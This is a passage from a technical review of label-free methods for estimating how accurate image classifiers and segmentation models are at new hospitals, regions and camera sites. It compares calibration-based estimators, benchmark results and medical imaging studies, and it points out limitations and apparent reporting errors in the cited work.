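This cut AC's average error to 1.6 points in the four labelled batches and 4.8 points in the new ones. The drop to 1.6 points shows that most of the error came from using one temperature for all batches. The gain was smaller on a collection of landmark photographs, where the error on new sites fell only from 9.4 to 8.1 points. Calibration improved on more than half of the new sites in each dataset but became slightly worse on the others, so results for each site are still needed even with this method.

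Yu, Bates and colleagues also prove a bound on the calibration error at a new site. The bound grows with the error at the known sites and with the distance between the new site's inputs and the closest mixture of inputs from the known sites. It also has a term for how well any single calibration rule could work at both the known sites and the new one. A hospital could estimate the distance from unlabelled scans, but it would need labels to measure the last term.

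Wald and colleagues point out that a model calibrated at several sites is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Going beyond mixtures takes stronger assumptions. For linear classifiers and normally distributed features, they prove that calibration carries over to new sites if the training sites are varied and number more than twice the spurious features. The three training hospitals in Camelyon17 would therefore be enough for only one spurious feature.

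### Multicalibration

Multicalibration means calibration in many groups of cases at once. The hope is that a new site will resemble some combination of these groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a fairness requirement for predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will repay a loan. In accuracy estimation, the prediction is about whether the classifier is right.

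The groups may overlap, but each must make up at least a minimum share of the source population. A fairly simple rule, such as a small decision tree, must also be able to identify a group's members from their data. The algorithm searches labelled cases for a group in which cases with similar predictions have an observed rate that differs from those predictions by more than a set tolerance. It corrects the predictions and repeats until no such group remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this correction need not make the predictions less accurate overall.

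The earlier model has confidence 0.8 on two kinds of scan but is right on 90% of one kind and 70% of the other. If the groups used for multicalibration include both kinds, it changes the confidences to 0.9 and 0.7. At the hospital where four in five scans are of the harder kind, AC then falls from 80% to 74%, which is the true accuracy.

The same reasoning extends from groups to weights. Let q(x) be the predicted probability that the classifier is right on x, and w(x) the importance weight of x for the site. Under covariate shift, AC's signed error at the site is

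E_source[ w(x) · (q(x) − 1[f(x) = y]) ].

Ordinary importance weighting estimates w for one site. Multicalibration instead uses only source labels to make this expression small for every w in a chosen class, so the developer needs no data from the site in advance. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a result that Michael Kim and colleagues call universal adaptability, in which the estimate at a new site is about as accurate as one from the best reweighting in the class. *Multi-CATE* (2024) likewise describes a small bias across a broad class of unknown shifts.

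The guarantee depends on the class containing weights close to the new site's actual weights. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) states this condition for its own version of the result. A larger class covers more sites, but the developer needs more labelled data to calibrate all of its groups.

A new hospital can fall outside the groups in several ways. It may use a stain that no source hospital used, which no reweighting can correct. Its patients may belong to a group that was too small in the source data, or one that differs in a way the images don't show. Treating each source hospital as a group doesn't solve this, because the new hospital isn't one of them. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend multicalibration when the new site is a subpopulation of the source, and warn against assuming calibration at other sites.

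The relation between scans and labels may also change. If a poorer scanner reduces accuracy on the harder kind of scan from 70% to 50%, the hospital's true accuracy is 58%. The multicalibrated model still gives 74%, which is 16 points too high. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) defines groups by labels as well as inputs to cover some such changes. The developer still has to choose those groups before seeing the hospital's labels, and the guarantee does not cover a change that none of them represents.

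## How large are the errors on benchmark test sets, regions and cameras?

The average error of one method, ATC, ranges from 0.8 points on some test sets to 18 on others. The low errors come mostly from new photographs of familiar things, and the high ones from kinds of object or places missing from the training data. A new region or camera is more like the high-error cases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

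Guillory and colleagues tested twelve ImageNet networks on six natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, artistic renditions and sketches. Assuming that source accuracy still held gave an average error of 23 points. AC was off by 9.2 points and plain DoC by 7.2, with overlapping margins of error. The regression fitted on corrupted images had the lowest error, 5.0 points. Guillory and colleagues also call that version DoC, so it is easy to mistake 5.0 for the error of the simple subtraction.

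These averages mix easy and hard sets. AC's error was at most 5 points on the video frames and on one version of the new photographs, but much larger on renditions and sketches. The regression cut the error by nearly half on each kind of shift, but its error on renditions and sketches was still larger than AC's on the other sets.

ImageNet-A, the set of photographs chosen because a classifier had got them wrong, was far harder, and the networks' accuracy on it was 87 points below their source accuracy. AC was off by 47.6 points on average, plain DoC did about as badly, and the regression was off by 38.9. Fitting the regression line on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced the error to 29.3. Hospitals don't select scans this way, but the result shows roughly how large the errors become when a model assigns high confidence to its mistakes.

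Garg and colleagues introduced ATC a year later and compared it with AC and DoC on many more test sets. The table gives the MAE in points for one network design, DenseNet121, averaged over four training runs. All three methods use temperature scaling, and ATC uses negative entropy as its score.

| Test sets | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts (4 sets) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
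| ImageNet, corrupted (95 sets) | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected (1 set) | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted (95 sets) | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted (95 sets) | 13.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| BREEDS Entity-13, new categories | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| BREEDS Entity-30, new categories | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
| BREEDS Living-17, new categories | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, new categories | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

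ATC has the lowest error in every row. Its smallest error, 0.8 points, is the least relevant to a new site because three of the four test sets it was measured on are attempts to recreate ImageNet.

The BREEDS rows cover unfamiliar categories of familiar objects, such as new breeds of dog. On new images of the categories the models had trained on, ATC's error was 4.2, 7.6, 4.2 and 10.3 points, in the order of the table, so unfamiliar categories added 2 to 8 points. A hospital whose patients have a tumour subtype unfamiliar to the model is in a similar position. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that ATC's errors on unfamiliar categories are still large.

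The best settings also vary between test sets. Temperature scaling cut ATC's error on the natural ImageNet shifts from 2.1 to 0.8 points but raised it on the corrupted images from 2.6 to 4.9. Without labels, there is no way to know which of these a site's images resemble.

Baek and colleagues averaged errors over many networks on each test set, rather than over many test sets for one network. ALine-D and ATC were nearly equal on the newly collected and corrupted photographs. ALine-D was off by 1.1 points on one new version of CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on another, compared with 1.2 and 4.4 for ATC. ATC did better on newly collected ImageNet photographs, where it was off by 1.1 points and ALine-D by 2.1. The reported error for AC on those photographs is 66.2 points, which is hard to believe for an average over about fifty networks and may be a misplaced decimal point.

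### Ten methods on 29 test sets

ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues' benchmark, covers far more kinds of shift. Its 29 test sets include variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, six datasets from WILDS, six collections where models are trained on some domains and tested on another, and three sets that each contain a single group on which models do badly. It comes with 1,444 trained models, 30 to 120 for each source dataset.

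Five of the ten methods are ATC, DoC, agreement, COT and COTT. The other five compute a score that should rise or fall with accuracy:

- Nuclear norm and MaNo both measure the size of the table of predicted probabilities, which is larger when predictions are confident.
- Dispersion measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's internal features.
- Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction survives small alterations to the image.
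- MDE averages an energy, a quantity calculated from the network's outputs.

Most of these scores aren't on the scale of accuracy, so Yu and colleagues compare the methods by rank correlation and call a method effective on a test set if the correlation is above 0.7. By that standard, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 sets, ATC on 19 and DoC on five. On 21 of the sets, fewer than half of the ten methods were effective. A selection of the results:

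| Test set | What changes | ATC | DoC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Severe corruption | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| FMoW | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
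| iWildCam | Camera | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only ill women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Nine of the ten methods worked on corrupted CIFAR images. But only four worked on ImageNet-C, where Yu and colleagues used just the most severe level of corruption, and two worked on a smaller version of that dataset.

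Some natural shifts aren't hard either. NICO++ varies its photographs' backgrounds, and nine methods ranked the models well on it. Yu and colleagues suggest that its shift is mostly covariate shift, since a dog has the same label on grass as on rock.

The score from the tenth method, MDE, had a correlation of −0.83 with accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A user who knew that the score falls as accuracy rises could reverse it. The benchmark counts MDE as ineffective, so the benchmark's averages over methods are somewhat pessimistic where MDE's correlation is consistently negative.

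The worst results came from the three sets that each contained a single group. Most blond people in CelebA's training set of face photographs are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues blame such overconfidence for the failures.

COT and COTT have a further problem on CelebA. COT assumes that classes are as common as in the source, but every face in the test set is in the class "blond". The more blond men a model classifies correctly, the further its predictions move from the source frequencies and the lower COT's estimate becomes. The estimate's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.92, so COT ranked the models almost in reverse.

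The 30 CelebA models are five training runs of each of six setups. Their test set has only 180 images, so a model's measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 3.7 points, and the ranking by measured accuracy is partly noise. But noise would move the correlations towards zero, and couldn't by itself produce one of −0.92.

Yu and colleagues tested whether small groups are difficult in themselves by ranking the models separately on each of the seven categories in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These groups had no strong spurious correlation, and the average correlation over five methods stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. The failures therefore seem to depend on shortcuts the models learned.

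The type of model also affects the results. Earlier studies often reported correlations above 0.95, but some calculated them only among models of the same design. On PACS, ATC, COTT and neighbourhood invariance ranked models better when the models started from CLIP instead of a network pre-trained on labelled images. Agreement worked best with the labelled pre-training. A larger network design made most methods worse, but not ATC.

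A weak overall ranking can still be good enough for choosing a model. On ImageNet-A, the matrix-norm method had a rank correlation of only about 0.42, but 82% of the models it placed in the top tenth belonged there.

A method can also estimate accuracy well but rank models badly. On the RxRx1 cell images, DoC had a rank correlation of −0.74 in ODP-Bench, while Baek and colleagues, using other models, found that its average error was only 0.75 points. When models have similar accuracies, small errors are enough to put them in the wrong order.

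### Regions

FMoW, the collection of satellite images, is the main test of label-free estimates across regions. Baek and colleagues report these average errors in points for its pooled test set, alongside those for the iWildCam camera traps:

| Method | FMoW, five regions pooled | iWildCam, 48 cameras pooled |
|---|---|---|
| ALine-D | 1.30 | 4.95 |
| ALine-S | 1.44 | 6.01 |
| ATC | 1.53 | 12.12 |
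| DoC | 2.60 | 5.02 |
| AC | 2.89 | 4.46 |
| Agreement read directly as accuracy | 8.99 | 7.35 |

On FMoW, a model with 60% source accuracy loses about 7 points, so every method except the last is clearly better than assuming no change. The formula for DoC in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign and would raise the estimate when confidence falls. The results can't have come from that formula, because its error on FMoW would have been larger than the fall in accuracy.

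Garg and colleagues tested ATC on twelve FMoW test sets, ten of which each cover a single region. They plot the results for each one, but their tables give only the average error over all twelve, 2.72 points. Neither the tables nor the text gives an error for Africa, where accuracy is lowest.

If the errors on the two sets that pool all regions were near the 1.53 points that Baek and colleagues found, the errors on the ten regional sets would average about 3 points. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different networks, but it suggests that ATC does reasonably well in a typical region. Africa is atypical, so the average is little help in judging ATC's error there.

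The error can also depend on the training run. For DenseNet121, AC's error after temperature scaling averaged 12.8 points on the twelve sets, with a standard deviation of 12.1 across four runs. Scaling may have failed in one of those runs, since AC's error without scaling was 33.5 points, and three runs near 6 points and one near 33 would give nearly the same average and standard deviation. For ResNet50, another network design, the average was 5.0 points and the standard deviation 0.3. ATC's error varied by less than half a point for both networks.

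Researchers who make maps from satellite data face the same problem and more often report results by region. *Scalable Geospatial Data Generation Using AlphaEarth Foundations Model* (2025) describes models that extend a vegetation map of the United States into Canada. With 13 vegetation classes, the best accuracies were 83% in western Canada, 69% in southern Canada and 68% in the southern United States. With 80 classes, they were 68%, 40% and 48%.

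Stark and Sopasakis (2026), in *When local gains fail to transfer*, used AUC to measure how well models predict where wildfires are likely to burn. AUC is the chance that a model gives a burned place a higher score than an unburned one. A model's AUC within its own region did not predict how well it would do in a new one. Models from other regions had AUCs 0.09 to 0.18 lower than a model fitted inside the target fire, but the AUC of a model from an earlier fire twelve kilometres away was only 0.04 lower.

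Labels from the right region can also give wrong estimates if they come from convenient places. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (2026) uses five European regions where registers record the crop in every declared parcel, so the true performance is known. Field teams tend to label parcels near roads and skip small or remote ones. Under the worst such pattern in each region, a standard check on held-out labels overstated macro-F1, which weights every crop equally, by up to 0.18. Unlike the FMoW results, the study includes the largest error in any region.

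### The area of applicability

Map-makers also have a method for deciding where a known error rate still applies. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define the area of applicability as the area in which a model's cross-validation error holds on average. Cross-validation splits the labelled data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. The method then works as follows:

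1. Put all the predictors, such as rainfall and temperature, on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the model.
2. For each new location, find the distance to the most similar training point, measured in these weighted predictors and not in kilometres.
3. Divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Calculate the same index for every training point, using only training points from other folds.
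5. Set a threshold from those values. New locations above it are outside the area.

In their illustration, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. The location therefore differs more from its nearest training point than training points differ from each other on average.

The fourth step makes the area depend on how the developer measured the error. If the folds are random, most held-out points have a close neighbour in another fold, so the measured error is low but the area is small. If each fold is a separate block of land, the neighbours are further away, so the measured error is higher but applies to a larger area.

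Meyer and Pebesma chose the threshold by simulation. They created 81 artificial variables across Europe from real climate data, drew samples of 25 to 100 locations, and trained a random forest on each sample. They repeated this three times, producing 972 simulated maps with known true values. With the threshold set at the level that 95% of training points fall below, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. Outside the area, the error was considerably higher.

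The 0.002 is an average over 972 maps, so differences in opposite directions can cancel, as they do between hospitals in a pool. Meyer and Pebesma also picked the threshold on the same simulations they used to evaluate it. The simulated variable depends on climate in the same way everywhere, so covariate shift holds by design.

Later software uses a different cut-off, which *waywiser* (2023) gives as the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts the training points within the cut-off of a new location, because many similar points support a prediction better than one does.

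According to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), cross-validation overestimates accuracy when a map extends into conditions unlike those in the training data, even if the folds are spatial blocks. The estimate is closer to the true accuracy when the map covers only the area of applicability.

Unlike AC and ATC, this method gives the developer the option of making no estimate for a region. If most African images lay outside the area, the developer would know not to apply the source error there. But the source error may not hold inside the area either. If the same roof shape belongs to a house in one region and a workshop in another, the images resemble the training images and the index stays low even though the model is wrong.

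The method is harder to apply to photographs, because a pixel isn't a meaningful predictor in the way rainfall is. One could instead measure distances between a network's internal features, an option Meyer and Pebesma mention but don't use because it would tie the method to neural networks. At a new camera trap, an unfamiliar background might put every photograph outside the area of applicability, including those the model classifies correctly.

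### Cameras

Pooling several sites doesn't guarantee a small error. On iWildCam, no method in Baek and colleagues' comparison had an average error below 4 points, although the test set mixes 48 cameras and errors at different cameras can cancel.

ATC came close to ALine-D on FMoW but did worst here, with an average error of 12.1 points. The line fitted to the true accuracies implies that a model with 75% source accuracy would lose about 8 points, so for such a model an error of 12.1 points would be worse than assuming no change. AC, the simplest method, had the lowest error.

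ODP-Bench puts the methods in almost the opposite order. Yu and colleagues found that ATC ranked 90 models on iWildCam better than any other method, though its correlation of 0.67 was still below their standard. DoC's correlation was 0.34. The two studies used different models, but both results could be true of the same ones. A method that overstates every model's accuracy by about 12 points can still rank the models fairly well, which would help an operator choose between them. A method that gives nearly the same reasonable estimate for every model can have a small average error, but it would help only an operator whose model's accuracy was close to the average.

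Results labelled "iWildCam" aren't always comparable either. *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels* (2026) uses the version from a 2021 competition, where 91 of the 414 cameras are test cameras, rather than the WILDS version, which has 48 test cameras.

TerraIncognita is an older collection of camera-trap photographs. According to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), the study behind it, by Sara Beery and colleagues, was the first to show carefully that species-recognition models do poorly at new locations, because they associate species with the background, vegetation and lighting of particular cameras. The ODP-Bench version has 24,330 photographs in ten classes, divided into four domains with different camera locations. Yu and colleagues train on three domains, test on the fourth, and average the rank correlations over the four choices of test domain.

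None of the ten methods was effective on it. The nuclear norm had the highest average correlation, 0.44, and ATC's was 0.37. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether each domain is a single camera. If it is, this is the benchmark's closest test to an operator's decision, and an operator couldn't rely on these methods even to choose among the 30 models. The benchmark doesn't report errors in percentage points for these domains.

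More recent camera-trap studies still use labels to measure accuracy at new sites, and their results show how much accuracy varies between sites. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) reports 86% accuracy for an African forest model on validation data from several countries. In separate tests, the model scored 89% in forest interiors, 86% at park edges and 72% on riverbanks. A label-free method that correctly estimated the validation accuracy would be 14 points too high for a typical riverbank.

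Some camera-trap researchers account for this variation in their margins of error. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calculates its margins by resampling whole camera sites, where the data include site labels, because photographs from one camera aren't independent. Resampling single photographs would usually make the margins too narrow. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) supports earlier warnings that a reported camera-trap accuracy depends heavily on where and how it was measured.

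The same study discusses an automatic predator trap that arms itself only when a model identifies a target species with high confidence. It recommends checking such a trap on local images of non-target species before using it.

*Cross-Modal Corroboration for Annotation-Free Wildlife Monitoring* (2026) tries to check a camera network without labels by comparing the hours at which an image model detected animals with the hours at which a separate sound model did. The two patterns were similar, which is evidence that the cameras were recording real animals. This isn't an estimate of accuracy, because a model can detect animals at the right time of day and still confuse species. The comparison also pools all six sites, so one faulty camera could go unnoticed.

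Data now exist for a proper test by camera. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) introduces StreamTrap, a collection of 546 camera traps, and reports accuracy separately for some of them. Someone could run AC, DoC and ATC on the same photographs and publish a signed error for each camera.

Until then, the pooled iWildCam errors set a lower limit on the average error at individual cameras. The pooled error of AC, DoC or ATC can't exceed the weighted average size of the camera errors, so across the models Baek and colleagues tested, those errors must average at least 12.1 points for ATC, 5.0 for DoC and 4.5 for AC.

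Chance also adds error at cameras with few photographs, though it hardly affects the pool. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at a camera and has confidence 0.7 on every photograph. AC estimates 70%, but the model's actual accuracy will vary by chance. The standard deviation would be 0.2 points over the 42,791 photographs in the iWildCam test set, and 3.3 points over 194 photographs, the median per camera in the whole dataset. If those 194 photographs came in bursts of ten that the model gets either all right or all wrong, the standard deviation would be about 10 points.

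## What happens when the estimates are checked hospital by hospital?

The whole test set of Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides, comes from one hospital, so it allows a single-site check that the satellite and camera-trap collections don't. Other medical studies cover more hospitals, but most report an average across them.

### One hospital, many models

Baek and colleagues estimated the accuracy of at least 150 networks at the Camelyon17 test hospital. The errors below are averages over networks, in percentage points:

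| Method | MAE at the test hospital |
|---|---|
| ALine-D | 5.47 |
| Agreement read directly as accuracy | 6.79 |
| ALine-S | 8.31 |
| ATC | 11.93 |
| AC | 13.30 |
| DoC | 13.57 |

All of these are more accurate than assuming no change, which would overestimate accuracy by about 20 points for a typical model with 95% source accuracy. But an average error of 12 or 13 points is too large for most decisions about a tumour detector, and the error at a real hospital might be larger. For AC, DoC and ATC, Baek and colleagues calculated the error with and without temperature scaling and reported the smaller one, but a hospital without labels can't tell which one is smaller.

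ALine-D did best even though agreement didn't follow a line at this hospital, and Baek and colleagues can't yet explain why. Its error of 5.5 points is still about as large as the differences between models. In Koh and colleagues' ten training runs of one network, accuracy at this hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so using their average accuracy as the estimate for every run would give an average error of about 5 points. Baek and colleagues' networks are more varied, so the comparison is rough, but ALine-D may be estimating the general level of accuracy at the hospital without showing much about the particular model.

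Source accuracy doesn't help much to tell the models apart either. It accounts for about a quarter of the variation between them at this hospital, so knowing it narrows the likely range of a model's accuracy by only about a seventh (on the probit scale).

All 150 models were tested at the same hospital. If its staining makes every model overconfident, the errors will all be in the same direction, and testing more models there won't show whether the next hospital would have the same effect. The 85,054 test patches also come from only ten slides, so a single unusual slide could influence the result. Koh and colleagues chose this hospital because its patches looked the most different.

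The methods may rank differently on other datasets. Using agreement directly as the accuracy estimate ranked second here but last on the FMoW satellite images, where ATC's average error was only 1.5 points.

### When one class is much more common

Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, but most medical data are less balanced. HAM10000 contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. Of these, 67% show ordinary moles, 11% show melanomas and 1% show dermatofibromas (harmless lumps).

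*Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022) explains why class imbalance biases these estimates. A model trained on imbalanced data often mistakes a rare class for the common one but seldom does the reverse. Its predictions of the common class therefore include many mistakes, and it is overconfident in those predictions. Its predictions of a rare class are usually right, but it is underconfident in them.

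A single correction for all classes can match the overall accuracy while making the rare class worse. Suppose a model sorts lesions into benign and melanoma, with these results on the source:

| Predicted class | Share of lesions | Mean confidence | Correct | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 95% | 90% | −5 |
| Melanoma | 10% | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| All | 100% | 92.5% | 89% | −3.5 |

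DoC subtracts 3.5 points from the model's confidence in every prediction, although the melanoma predictions need 10 points added. At a specialist clinic where the model labels 40% of lesions as melanoma, and confidence and accuracy within each predicted class stay the same, mean confidence is 85% and true accuracy is 86%. DoC estimates 81.5%.

The remedy is to correct each class separately:

1. Group the labelled source cases by the class the model predicts. Grouping by true class wouldn't work, because the site doesn't know the true classes.
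2. Measure the share of correct predictions in each group.
3. Give each group its own temperature, DoC correction or ATC threshold, chosen so that the estimate for the group equals that share.
4. At the site, group the cases by predicted class, apply each group's parameter, and average over all cases.

In the example, class-specific DoC gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86%, which is correct. Class-specific ATC would use one threshold with 10% of the source's benign predictions below it and another with 20% of its melanoma predictions below it. A single threshold would put too many melanoma predictions below it because the model is less confident about them.

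The example works because a melanoma prediction is right equally often at both places. Label shift changes how often predictions are right. Where melanoma is more common, a larger share of benign predictions are wrong. In a later, extreme test, Li and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 with some classes 100 times as common as others, then tested them on corrupted images from only the two rarest classes. Class-specific parameters reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large.

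The 2022 study also tested the corrections on real institutions. Li and colleagues trained a network on HAM10000 and estimated its accuracy on six skin-lesion datasets from elsewhere. These errors are averages over the six datasets and two training runs:

| Method | One parameter | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| DoC | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| ATC | 7.1 | 5.8 |

Uncorrected AC was off by 20.1 points. The abstract reports an 18% improvement, from 7.1 to 5.8 points of error, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the 7.6 points reported for class-specific ATC, the best method in the table, is the standard deviation across datasets, then its error was at least 14 points for at least one institution's dataset. Errors can't be negative, so they couldn't otherwise average 5.8 points and vary that much.

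### MOVAL on skin lesions

The same group later turned the idea into a software tool called MOVAL. Besides maximum confidence, Li and colleagues include other measures of certainty, such as entropy and energy (the quantity behind the MDE score). They recommend MOVAL Ensemble, which averages the corrected probabilities from three estimators.

On classification, the ensemble's reported error is 3.09 points, 36.4% lower than the best existing method's 4.86. These figures are averages over three tasks. Two use artificially corrupted CIFAR photographs, with 95 corruptions each, and only the third uses data from real new sites, seven skin-lesion datasets from other institutions.

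On those seven datasets, the average error was 3.9 points, compared with 6.9 for the same existing method. Correcting each class accounts for only part of the gain, because ordinary ATC with a single threshold had an error of 4.9 points when it used energy instead of confidence. Li and colleagues also choose a different trio of estimators for each task and score. If they based that choice on results from the test sites, the reported errors are somewhat optimistic, because a new hospital would not have such results.

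The average gives the same weight to a dataset of 200 photographs as to one of 12,413. The patients also differ greatly between datasets, with ordinary moles making up 99% of the photographs in the Vienna dataset and 34% in the Barcelona one. By the same reasoning as before, the standard deviation of 3.8 points implies that at least one institution had an error of 7 points or more.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for this task. A model that called every lesion in the Vienna dataset an ordinary mole would be 99% accurate and miss all 34 melanomas. The sensitivity for each class, which is the share of true cases that the model finds, matters more to clinics and patients. An accuracy estimate can be close even when the sensitivity estimate is badly wrong. MOVAL's sensitivity estimates were off by an average of 23.0 points on the seven datasets, with a standard deviation of 15.1.

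### Outlining organs and lesions

In segmentation, a model outlines an organ or lesion by classifying every pixel of a scan. Accuracy is nearly useless for this task because most pixels are background, so a model that outlines nothing still classifies almost all of them correctly. Researchers usually report the F1 score instead, also called the Dice score. It is twice the area where the model's outline and the expert's overlap, divided by the sum of the two outlined areas.

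MOVAL estimates F1 by letting the model's probabilities stand in for the expert's outline:

estimated F1 = 2 · Σ_outlined pᵢ / (number of outlined pixels + Σ_all pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the corrected probability that pixel i belongs to the lesion. Suppose the model outlines 100 pixels with a probability of 0.8 each, and the probabilities of all other pixels add up to 20. The estimate is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 80%.

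Li and colleagues tested this on three kinds of MRI scan. They trained each model at one site or on one scanner, then tested on artificially altered scans and real scans from elsewhere. All the figures below are MOVAL Ensemble's average errors in points, and none is for a single hospital.

| Task | F1, altered scans | F1, real new sites | Sensitivity, real new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (4 new sites) | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
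| Prostate (5 new datasets) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Stroke lesions in the brain (12 new scanners) | 2.1 | 25.5 | 29.3 |

The heart and prostate results are good, and the small spread across the four heart sites (0.4 points for F1) suggests that none of them had a large error. For stroke lesions, the error on real scanners was twelve times the error on altered scans. A developer who checked the method only on altered scans would have expected an error of about 2 points at a new hospital. The published average of 7.7 points for the prostate and brain tasks together also obscures the large stroke error, because it combines three errors of about 2 points with one of 25.5.

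The estimate may fail because the formula doesn't account for lesions that the model misses completely. When the model gives a lesion's pixels probabilities near zero, they add almost nothing to the sums, so the estimate doesn't drop. In the example above, suppose 80 of the 100 outlined pixels are correct and the true lesion has 100 pixels. The true F1 is then 80%, which matches the estimate. If the model also misses a second lesion of 200 pixels in this way, the true F1 falls to 40%, but the estimate stays at 80%.

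The results fit this explanation. On the 12 scanners, the estimated precision (the share of outlined pixels that are correct) was off by 7.9 points, compared with 29.3 for sensitivity. The estimates seem to miss mainly the pixels that the model should have outlined but didn't. Combining energy with class-specific thresholds after temperature scaling gave a lower F1 error, 16.8 points. But this combination did worse than the ensemble on some other tasks, and a hospital couldn't know when to prefer it.

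Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner or imaging protocol. They advise users to make sure that the new patients come from similar regions and populations, with similar patterns of disease, and that experts at both sites label the same way. Two departments of one hospital might meet these conditions, but a hospital buying a model from another country often won't.

Another approach trains a second network to predict the F1 score directly from the scan and the outline. In a 2022 comparison by Li and colleagues, such a network's estimates were off by 5.2 points on altered prostate scans, but by an average of 19.3 points across five datasets from other institutions, where class-specific ATC was off by 4.3. A network that learns to recognise bad outlines at one institution may not recognise them at another.

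Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data*, reverse the problem. They use UniverSeg, a foundation model that learns to outline a structure from a few example images with outlines. If the outlines a hospital's model produces are good, they should also be good examples for UniverSeg. The method works as follows:

1. Train the segmentation model and save a version every five passes through the data, 20 in all.
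2. For each version, measure the true F1 on labelled test images.
3. Give UniverSeg up to 64 of those images with the version's own outlines as examples. Have it outline the training images, and score the result against the experts' outlines.
4. Fit a straight line from UniverSeg's score to the version's true F1.
5. At a new site, repeat the third step with the site's scans and the finished model's outlines, and read the estimate off the line.

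The average error in F1 was 2.5 points over six datasets of X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and skin photographs, ranging from 0.7 points on one of the ultrasound sets to 5.9 on abdominal CT. But Zou and colleagues' held-out test images come from the same six datasets, so the experiment doesn't include a new hospital. The line also describes how the two scores change as a model trains, and that relationship may not hold when the scanner changes. The regression on confidence had the same weakness when its line came from blurred images.

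For the three-dimensional scans, Zou and colleagues kept only slices in which the expert had marked at least 20 pixels. A hospital without expert outlines can't select its slices this way. The rule also excludes slices with no lesion, where a model may outline one that isn't there.

### Ranking models with provisional labels

A hospital that has several models to choose from may first want to know which is best. SUDO, a test by Kiyasseh and colleagues, tries to answer this by giving the unlabelled cases provisional labels and seeing which labels make sense. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, apply it to chest X-rays. For each model the procedure is:

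1. Sort the hospital's scans by the model's probability of pneumonia and divide them into, say, ten groups of equal size.
2. Take one group and label all its scans "healthy". Add an equal number of source scans with confirmed pneumonia, and train a simple classifier to separate the two.
3. Measure that classifier's AUC on held-back source scans, for which the true labels are known.
4. Label the same group "pneumonia" instead, add confirmed healthy scans from the source, and train and test a second classifier.
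5. Subtract the second AUC from the first.

If nearly everyone in the group is healthy, the first classifier learns to tell healthy lungs from ill ones and does well on the source scans. The second is trained to separate healthy scans from other healthy scans, so it learns nothing useful, and the difference in performance between the two is large and positive. The difference is large and negative when most of the group is ill, and close to zero when the group is evenly mixed.

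A good model should produce nearly pure groups, at least at the two ends of its probability scale. SUDO averages the absolute differences, starting with the most extreme groups and adding the others step by step. The model's score is the area under the curve of this average plotted against the share of scans covered.

The test has weaknesses of its own. In both training sets, one class comes entirely from the new hospital and the other from the source. A classifier can therefore separate them by how each scanner's images look instead of by the state of the lungs, which shrinks both the differences and the scores. Because SUDO ignores the sign, a model that gave ill patients the lowest probabilities would score as well as one that gave them the highest.

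Larrea and colleagues ranked six foundation models, five medical and one general. They used three labelled X-ray collections in turn as the source, and always used a fourth, PadChest, as the new hospital's data. When they trained a small classifier for each model on the source labels, SUDO's ranking correlated at 0.943 with the true ranking for all three sources.

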